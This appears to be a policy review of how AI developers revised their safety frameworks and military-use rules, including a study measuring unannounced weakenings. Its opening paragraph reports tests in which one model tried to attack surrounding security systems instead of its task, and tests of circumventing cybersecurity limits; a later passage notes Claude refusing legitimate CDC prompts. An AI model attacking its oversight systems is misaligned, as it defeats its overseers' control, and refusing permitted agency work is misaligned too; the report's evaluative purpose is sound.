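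The evidence for Astra's safeguards shows why a published standard would have helped. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cybersecurity limits, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Those are large improvements, and OpenAI has other protections for when a model fails to refuse. But an outsider could not use version 2 to judge whether 91.5% was enough.

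The episode shows that a framework can slow a developer down, despite the weakened commitments. It is weaker evidence that the framework forced OpenAI to act against its wishes, because the break-in had already given the company a strong reason to be careful, and OpenAI itself decided what the halt rule required.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and version 2.0 in February 2025. Zhu did not trace the changes between those versions. The most significant loosening Zhu found was in version 3.0, which relaxed a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

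In version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must already have been used to accelerate progress, and the comparison is with unspecified "historical rates". Dropping "can" may matter more than dropping the 2x figure, which has attracted the most attention but was only an example. Under the old wording, a model could cross the threshold before anyone used it to speed up research.

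Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance. Requiring actual use makes the threshold sharper in one sense, because it is easier to establish what a model has done than what it could do, but removing the number and the dates makes it less sharp. The change seems to be mainly loosening, with a little learning.

Version 3.0 also made it harder to tell who is responsible for decisions by replacing the names of three councils with an "appropriate governance function". Outsiders now have less chance of finding out whether the right people reviewed a decision. A company may reasonably want to reorganise its committees without revising its framework each time, but DeepMind could have kept that freedom by publishing the current names elsewhere. Its announcement did not clearly disclose this or any of the other weakened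 commitments, so this change also reads as loosening.

The same revision contained some improvements. DeepMind described its risk assessments in more detail, including how it identifies risks, analyses a model's abilities and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also said it would continue to apply protections before a model reached a threshold.

Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework was mostly a tightening, with ten commitments strengthened and six weakened. The main addition was a set of "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, alongside the existing thresholds. Version 3.0 had reserved those thresholds for the most critical threats, so the new levels may restore attention to some less extreme ones. DeepMind also listed the changes in the framework itself, whereas it had relied on announcements for the previous two revisions. These additions look like learning, because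 they build on DeepMind's earlier approach and make its revisions easier to follow, but they do not cancel the earlier loosening.

### Meta

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. By 28 March, it had replaced the file with a different text under the same version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable existing ones, while the new text covered only those that exceeded them. Meta also changed part of the test for withholding a model, from whether the model contributed to "a catastrophic outcome" to whether it contributed to "a threat scenario". It published no explanation for either edit. The narrower scope looks like a loosening.

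In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with a much fuller document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it counted as version 2. The best-known change is to the instruction for models that reach the High threshold, which in version 1.1 meant that they would significantly help someone bring about a catastrophe. Meta changed that instruction from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

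The change was smaller than the labels suggest. Even in version 1.1, Meta planned to reduce the risk of a High model to moderate levels, which suggests it might release the model afterwards. Under version 2, Meta may deploy the model only after confirming that the mitigations in place reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If tests suggest the model without mitigations is High, Meta also needs "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations would withstand deliberate attacks.

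Meta's default has still moved from withholding such a model to releasing it under conditions, and Meta decides whether it has met them. Zhu classifies the change as a weakening that also contains a strengthening. It seems to be both, because the new rule better explains what would make a release safe but also makes release the expected outcome. Meta listed the change openly, although the entry Zhu quotes gives no reason for it.

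Meta's 57 new commitments are a third of all the additions Zhu found across seven developers. Version 2 covers much more than version 1.1, but the count does not measure how much safer the revision made Meta's models, since it includes statements of what Meta "may" do. Meta also strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened 11. Overall, Meta appears to be filling in a thin early policy more than steadily abandoning it.

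### xAI

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, published two drafts of its framework in February 2025. It then issued new versions in August and December of that year and in June 2026. It never published a changelog, an announcement or any other account of what it had changed, so there are no company reasons to weigh.

In the February drafts, xAI committed to having outsiders try to break its safeguards. In August, it replaced this with a commitment that didn't guarantee outside testers. A company's own staff can test thoroughly and may know the system better than outsiders do, but they work for the company whose product they are judging, and the public has no independent way to learn what they found. Without a stated reason, the change looks like a loosening.

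xAI also dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty. In December 2025, it required a model to lie in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a test of whether models say things that contradict their own beliefs. It planned to add limits based on other tests. By June 2026, it had replaced the number with a general promise to decide whether each risk it identified was acceptable, allowing a margin of security.

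The old limit was lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass, and it was a narrow measure of catastrophic risk. The new wording covers every risk that xAI identifies. Its reference to "systemic" risks resembles the language OpenAI uses to meet European rules, so xAI may have rewritten the passage to fit the law. If so, the change is partly an improvement. But anyone could check whether a model met the old limit by running the MASK test, and no comparable test exists for the new rule. Stelling and colleagues argue that explicit limits give outsiders a reference point that makes later weakening visible. xAI could have kept or lowered the number while adding the broader rule. The change seems to loosen the policy, though it may also reflect learning.

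xAI did not explain its favourable changes either. Between August and December 2025, it strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one, all without an announcement, so its silence is not simply a way of hiding bad news. It also left small edits unexplained. Two days after publishing the August version, xAI replaced the file with one that no longer named "AISI", apparently a government AI institute, among the organisations that had helped choose topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu did not count that edit as material because it changed no commitment. A reader who noticed it could not have known whether xAI was correcting a mistake or had fallen out with the institute.

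## How have the rules on permitted uses of AI models changed?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all loosened their restrictions on military work since January 2024. OpenAI deleted a ban from its usage policy, Anthropic and Meta made exceptions for government customers, and Google withdrew a pledge about its own conduct. None of them cited another company's earlier change as a justification. In 2026, however, the Pentagon told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and demanded that Anthropic give up its last two limits. Over the same period, Anthropic tightened some of its rules for ordinary customers.

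| Date | Company | Change | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Deleted a ban on "military and warfare" | Said it had made the policy clearer |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | Announced the exceptions |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors | Announced the exception |
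| 4 February 2025 | Google | Removed pledges on weapons and surveillance | Announced new principles without pointing out the removal |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in its ban | Announced the change |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Allowed offensive cyber operations under its Pentagon terms | Left these terms out of its public policy |
| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic | Spelled out its bans on weapons software and surveillance, and relaxed a rule on voter targeting | Announced the changes five weeks ahead |

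### OpenAI deletes a ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy barred users from harming themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. The old wording, read plainly, prohibited even paperwork for an army, which the new policy allowed unless OpenAI decided that it caused harm.

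OpenAI deleted its ban on military and warfare uses without announcing it. The changelog described the revision as an attempt "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The deletion went unnoticed for only two days, until The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported it.

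But at least one careful reader seems to have missed the deletion of the military wording. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, summarised the same revision for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. The summary even mentions a ban on profanity in the names of custom chatbots, but not this deletion. OpenAI had reorganised the whole page, and Bai described the new general rules as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with examples added. Evidently, readers can miss a deletion in a large rewrite as well as in a small edit.

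Once reporters asked, OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson told Verdict that it had been unclear whether the old ban allowed this work. That is a good reason to permit defensive cybersecurity, but OpenAI could have done so with a narrow exception. OpenAI also declined to tell The Intercept whether the new rule against harm covered all military use.

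The experts The Intercept consulted mostly thought OpenAI had loosened its rules. Heidy Khlaaf, of the security firm Trail of Bits, said the new policy emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law", whereas the old one had clearly ruled out military uses, many of which are lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, thought OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. However, the old ban may have been weaker than it looked, since OpenAI had earlier refused to say whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon.

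OpenAI's defence work soon went beyond the DARPA example. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Deleting the ban removed an obstacle to both deals. But OpenAI may have deleted the ban because it already wanted defence work, in which case deleting it did not cause the later deals. Its spokesperson's remark that the revision would allow "discussions" about national security supports this reading.

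### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta, and Google's lost pledges

Anthropic kept its general rules, but since 6 June 2024 its *Usage Policy* has said that the company may agree different restrictions with certain government customers. *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced the first exceptions that month, which let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or warning of military action. The limits on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

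The clause that allowed these small exceptions was broad. It requires only that Anthropic judge a contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to address the potential harms, so Anthropic can allow an agency much more without changing the public policy.

Meta's licence rules for Llama, whose weights anyone can download, prohibited military and warfare uses. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin. This was a bigger step than Anthropic's first exceptions because it included arms manufacturers. Meta argued that America and its allies would benefit if American open models became the global standard ahead of China's. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. The ban had evidently not stopped them, and Meta could do little to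 enforce it once people had downloaded the weights.

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles bound Google, not its customers. In them, Google promised not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025, it replaced these pledges with broader commitments to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google cited global competition for leadership in AI when it announced the change, and argued that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International criticised the removal of the pledges.

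Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, describes all these changes together in Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, saying "And then, one after the other, they dropped this stuff". The article says all four companies once banned military applications, but Google never promised to refuse all military work. In 2018, it said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The promise it later withdrew was about weapons and surveillance.

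### Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuit against the government made it clearer how far the company had gone with its exceptions. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon's work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as analysis, by January 2026. The commercial policy forbids breaking into computer systems without their owners' permission, so the two sets of rules had diverged widely.

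Some of the exceptions were easy to justify. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A rule that stops the public from asking about dangerous diseases can easily be wrong for an agency whose job is to control them.

The Pentagon's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the military used Claude. Krishan points out that the limits also do not cover AI-assisted targeting. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a reported link between Claude and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. But he maintained that even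 such a use would not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

### The refusal and the court cases

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept.

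Amodei gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable.

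The Pentagon's spokesman replied that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. The disagreement was therefore largely about who should decide which uses to forbid. A clause allowing all lawful uses replaces a company's own list of forbidden uses with the law's, which matters most where the law has gaps. Khlaaf had made a similar objection to OpenAI's rewrite two years earlier.

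On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that more than 100 Google workers had already asked their company for limits like Anthropic's on its Gemini models. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

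Two courts have since reached opposite results on separate designations under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million before the dispute, when the same limits were in force. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

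Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still open in November. Neither ruling forces Anthropic to drop its limits, but it may lose the Pentagon as a customer if it keeps them. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and the Washington decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

### Stricter rules for everyone else

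Anthropic's public policy became more explicit during the same period. In August 2025, the company named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in its weapons ban and added cybersecurity rules, according to AIChief's *Anthropic Expands Safety Rules for Claude AI*, which summarises a report by The Verge. The earlier policy already banned weapons in general, so naming these types mostly clarified the existing ban.

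The revision that took effect in November 2026 went into more detail. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bans software for targeting and fire control, and arming drones or other unmanned vehicles. Its surveillance rules cover tracking people through data already collected, which is close to the danger Amodei described in February. Anyone who lets Claude control dangerous machinery without approving each action must now have a qualified person able to stop it at any time.

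Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says they drew on misuse the company had seen in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations. Some rules became looser. Anthropic lifted its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and took journalism off its list of high-risk uses, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The ban had also blocked harmless projects, such as translating voting instructions, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026). Together, the public changes look more like learning from experience than a slide down a slippery slope.

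Anthropic's usage policy still includes the clause on government contracts. Someone who compared only the public versions would conclude that the rules on weapons and hacking have become stricter since 2024, but Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon have become looser over that period.

### Did one step lead to the next?

As a shared customer, the US military may explain most of these policy changes. OpenAI wanted to work with DARPA, Anthropic cited the needs of public servants, and Meta and Google cited competition between countries. The military was becoming more interested in AI throughout this period, so all four companies could have moved in the same direction without influencing one another. They may still have influenced one another privately. For example, OpenAI took much of the early criticism, which could have made the same decision easier for the others, but none of the companies'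 public statements establish this.

Hegseth's remarks at the February meeting are the best evidence that earlier steps mattered. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. Those vendors' willingness made Anthropic easier to replace, which made its refusal more damaging to the company. This fits Volokh's definition of a slippery slope, even if nobody's idea of acceptable use has changed. It is also ordinary competition between suppliers, and Anthropic still did not give up the last two limits.

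Anthropic's history looks more like a slope. The company first allowed intelligence analysis, then offensive cyber operations, and then offered to drop all but two of its limits. The 2024 clause made each step easier by requiring only a new contract. But Amodei used this history as a reason to stop, arguing that Anthropic's contracts had never allowed the two remaining uses and that leaving them out had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

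The government feared a slippery slope toward more restrictions. Its lawyer told the Washington court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's record with the Pentagon does little to support this fear, since the company had repeatedly loosened its terms and was defending limits that had been in place from the beginning.

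The limit on autonomous weapons could also disappear without a slippery slope. Amodei based it on the unreliability of current models, so Anthropic could drop it once it judged newer models reliable enough. That would be learning if the judgement were correct, but outsiders would need to see the test results to know whether it was.

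## Can an outside reader detect the loosening?

Anyone who compares two versions of a safety framework line by line can find what changed, but people who rely on the developer's account of a revision will miss much of it. Zhu found that developers clearly identified little more than a third of the material changes they made. Developers were also vaguer about weakened commitments than about strengthened ones, though the evidence for this is less solid. Other organisations monitor these developers, but they are better at judging a framework's overall quality or noticing when a well-known promise is dropped than at catching small edits.

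### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, 43 in all. Nine were files that a developer had replaced without a new version label. The labelled versions formed 19 consecutive pairs. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of the pairs, including commitments that appeared only in the newer version. Five of the other pairs came with a redline, which shows readers every edit, so Zhu counted none of their changes as silent.

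Zhu first decided whether each commitment had changed materially, for example in its scope or the strength of its wording. This could depend on how a list was introduced. If a framework promised to test for dangers "including" several named ones, removing one was a material change, because the developer had guaranteed that it would test for that danger. Removing one from a list that began with "for example" was not material, because the general rule still applied.

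Zhu then recorded whether the developer had strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added the commitment. The last step was to ask what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, without reading the framework itself:

| Disclosure | What the developer's account reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta listed its change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
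| Partly announced | Which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how | Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence" when it began discussing improvements at least every twelve months instead of every six |
| Silent | Nothing specific enough to locate the change | OpenAI did not mention its weaker commitment to outside testing |

The "announced" category can include changes that were covered only by a general explanation. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a security commitment to delete model weights. Zhu counts this as announced because Anthropic had explained that it was replacing its unilateral promises with more realistic ones, but readers could not have learned from that explanation that this commitment was gone.

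### How much do developers leave out?

Zhu calls the share of material changes that a developer fails to identify the silent revision rate. There is a strict and a lenient version, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI, for example, made 42 material changes between the beta and version 2 of its framework. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate is 57% (24 ÷ 42) because it counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and the lenient rate is 24% (10 ÷ 42).

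Across the eight revisions that Zhu could score this way, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient reading. The 134 changes that were silent only on the strict reading were partly announced, so a reader would have known roughly where to look but not what to expect. These figures leave out xAI, which published no account of its revisions. If all 88 of its material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

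The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. When a developer covers three changes with one vague line, Zhu counts three partly announced changes, though someone else might reasonably count one. Zhu also calculated the rates by section, treating a section as announced if the developer announced any change in it. On this more forgiving measure, 49% of the changed sections were silent on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one.

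Longer explanations did not reliably cover more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words, yet 67% of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Anthropic explained why it was loosening its unilateral commitments but never identified some of the individual changes, such as removing a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and moving its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 of its framework in only 358 words and had the lowest share of silent changes on that reading, 48%. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to be confident about this.

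Outside readers can notice a change that a developer doesn't announce. The Intercept reported within two days that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military uses, although OpenAI's changelog had not mentioned the deletion. The silent revision rate therefore measures how often developers leave changes for outside readers to find, not how often those readers miss them.

### Are weakened commitments harder to spot?

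Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer is left out, so no single developer is responsible for the result. These figures exclude the 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. That would overstate the strengthening, because some additions only describe what developers "may" do. Still, the additions show that the frameworks were growing as well as loosening.

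Developers were less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings:

| Disclosure | Weakenings (187) | Strengthenings (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30% | 48% |
| Partly announced | 37% | 22% |
| Silent | 33% | 30% |

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30% (p = 0.74). So developers left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but when they mentioned a change, they were less likely to make its direction clear if it was a weakening. For example, Google DeepMind described one weakening by saying it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

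Google DeepMind accounts for much of the gap. It did not clearly announce any of its 23 weakenings, but it announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without its two revisions, the strict figures would be 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but some of these comparisons involve very few strengthenings (OpenAI's has two). The evidence for an industry-wide pattern is therefore weaker than the pooled figures suggest.

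### Structural secrecy or decoupling?

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is structural secrecy, which Vaughan used to help explain the Challenger launch. People in a large organisation specialise, so each sees only part of the work and nobody sees how the small deviations add up. Similarly, the people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make, usually by theme. They might report that they made the safeguard requirements less prescriptive without noticing every promise this weakened.

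The other explanation is decoupling, an idea from Meyer and Rowan and from Brunsson. They described organisations that show outsiders a formal structure but act differently in practice. A developer that did this would advertise the protections it adds and say less about those it loosens.

Structural secrecy would leave gaps in a developer's account, but it gives no reason for weakenings to be less visible than strengthenings. Decoupling predicts that difference. Zhu therefore argues that decoupling fits the difference in visibility, and that structural secrecy fits the many partly announced changes, because developers described themes instead of individual commitments.

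The case for decoupling is less clear than this suggests. Developers did not omit weakenings much more often, so if they were managing appearances, they mostly did it through vague wording. Ordinary drafting could also produce vague wording. The team behind a new review process usually wants people to know about it, whereas a softer verb may result from shortening a paragraph. Zhu likewise notes that the people who write changelogs may simply champion the new measures, and draws no conclusion about intent.

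Published texts alone are unlikely to show whether the cause is structural secrecy or decoupling, but internal drafts or interviews with the drafters might. If it is structural secrecy, a developer's own leaders may not realise how far their framework has loosened, and a full list of changes could inform them. If it is decoupling, they may already know, and the list would mainly help outsiders.

### How reliable are the figures?

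Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and repeated it three times. They also recoded 249 disputed commitments without seeing Zhu's codes. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. The results show that different models can apply Zhu's rules fairly consistently, but people might still read the texts differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also one of the developers in the study.

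Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the sample of 50, the two other models scored at least 0.92 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material and on its direction. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on disclosure, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

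Nearly all these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The strict rate depends on that distinction, but the other models' codes gave fairly similar strict rates on the sample, 52% and 55% against 58% for Zhu's. The distinction matters more for the gap between weakenings and strengthenings, which is the least secure of the main findings because it appears only on the strict reading.

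The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate barely moved, from 67% to 64%. We can be fairly confident that developers left most changes at least partly unexplained, but the share they omitted entirely is much less certain.

It is also hard to say whether 64% is unusual, because Zhu had no other industry to compare it with. The closest comparison is Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), which examined how YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok disclosed policy changes in late 2025. Facebook gave more than two months' notice that it would use people's interactions with AI to personalise what they see, and announced the change by press release, by email and in its app. YouTube took colloidal silver off its list of harmful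 substances without advance notice. But Open Terms Archive collected examples to develop a classification and did not calculate a rate, so AI developers may be no worse than other companies at describing their revisions.

### What can other monitors see?

Three other projects track the same developers. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against fixed criteria. The Midas Project keeps a log of edits called the AI Policy Watchtower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains grades from a panel of experts. Their methods suit them to catching different things:

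| Type of loosening | Zhu's tracing | Scoring by criteria | Log of edits | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will" becomes "may" in a minor commitment | Yes | If a criterion covers it | Yes, as an edit | Unlikely |
| The developer replaces a file under the same version label | Yes | Only if someone scores it again | Yes, if the log covers that file | Unlikely |
| The developer openly withdraws a major promise | Yes | At the next scoring | Yes, as an edit | Yes |
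| The developer breaks a promise but leaves the text alone | No | No | No | Sometimes |

#### Scoring against fixed criteria

Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores (65 for each framework), so readers can check them. Softer wording can lower a score because firm promises score higher than discretionary ones.

Two developers revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind listed the evidence it would use when monitoring released models, including misuse incidents and updated threat models, and later shortened this list to "post-market monitoring". Both changes lowered the developers' scores.

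A score for only the latest version does not show what the developer used to promise. No framework scores above 10% for a commitment to look for previously unknown risks, and nine score zero. OpenAI's beta version included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk, but someone who saw only the current score could not tell OpenAI from a developer that had never made such a promise.

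Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2, not the current policy. The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good or the developer follows it. A developer could set its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

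#### Logging edits

According to Zhu, Watchtower's records include edits that companies did not announce. A continuing log is well suited to catching files that developers replace under the same label, which someone who compares only labelled versions would miss. Zhu found nine such replacements, and only Meta's changed any commitments.

Readers of a list of edits still have to work out which ones matter. Watchtower can show that a company made a particular edit without announcing it, but it does not measure how many material changes go unannounced. It also does not test whether edits that weaken a policy are harder to spot than edits that strengthen it.

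#### Grading by experts

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts considered what the companies had published and how they had behaved, including any safety incidents. They also used answers to a survey, which five of the companies completed. The panel could therefore notice some broken promises that they would have missed by only comparing texts. But the institute could not independently verify what the companies reported.

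The index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* rendered as "moving the goalposts". The framework texts support at least part of this conclusion. Besides the changes at Anthropic and Meta, version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

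Some of the panel's other claims became broader when repeated. In the detailed findings, one reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The summary attributes this judgement to reviewers in general and applies it to all four companies. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) then reported that companies had "quietly backed away" from safety protocols, although Anthropic had published its reasons for withdrawing the pause commitment, and Meta and OpenAI had listed their changes.

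According to the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". None of the four companies' frameworks contains such a plan, though some let a developer take its rivals' weaker safeguards into account. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Readers therefore have good reason to check the panel's claims against the frameworks, as they can for the pause commitments.

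A loosening may not show up in the grades. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, although the company withdrew its general pause commitment between them. It also kept the highest grade for its framework, a B-. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the reviewers' grades without publishing them individually. New reports or better research can therefore offset a withdrawn commitment, and outsiders cannot see by how much.

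#### When readers disagree or the old text is gone

Comparing versions requires the old text. The changelog for Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the host website. Readers can see what the company says it changed, but they cannot check it unless somebody saved a copy.

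Careful readers who have both texts can disagree about whether a commitment has weakened. GovAI treats Anthropic's pause commitment as lasting until version 3.0, whereas Zhu counts the interim measures in version 2.0 as an earlier, silent weakening. Both readings are defensible. The interim measures had to provide the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards. Version 2.2 also still promised to pause training of a model that matched or exceeded one needing ASL-3 security until that security was in place. But the original promise had also covered deployment, where interim measures could now replace a delay.

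## Did the loosening come in small steps, and does a slippery slope explain it?

Most of the loosening came in a few large rewrites. Anthropic's biggest rewrite was deliberate, and its main advocate has explained the decision in public. Pressure from competitors also influenced the rewrite's direction. A slippery slope may still have played a smaller part. Anthropic softened its promise to pause, then withdrew it sixteen months later, and the companies weakened dozens of commitments in the large rewrites without clearly announcing the changes.

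### How large were the steps?

Zhu counted the commitments that each revision weakened, including those the developer removed or moved to another document. Dividing this by the number of commitments in the earlier version gives the size of each step:

| Revision | Time between versions | Weakened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 13 months | 47 of 73 | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 9 months | 56 of 69 | 81% |
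| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.1 (traced separately) | 37 days | 4 of 60 | 7% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 16 months | 30 of 41 | 73% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 8 months | 17 of 33 | 52% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 7 months | 6 of 39 | 15% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 14 months | 11 of 49 | 22% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 12 months | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Naver (a South Korean internet company), 2024 version to 2.0 | 25 months | 11 of 17 | 65% |
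| xAI, first to second draft | 10 days | 1 of 42 | 2% |
| xAI, second draft to August 2025 | 6 months | 17 of 42 | 40% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 4 months | 1 of 43 | 2% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 months | 24 of 48 | 50% |

Anthropic's two rewrites and OpenAI's version 2 account for 133 of the 230 weakenings in Zhu's main sample (58%). This is partly because the frameworks they revised were long, with 183 of the 536 earlier commitments (34%). But if every commitment had been equally likely to weaken, these three revisions would have had only about 79 weakenings.

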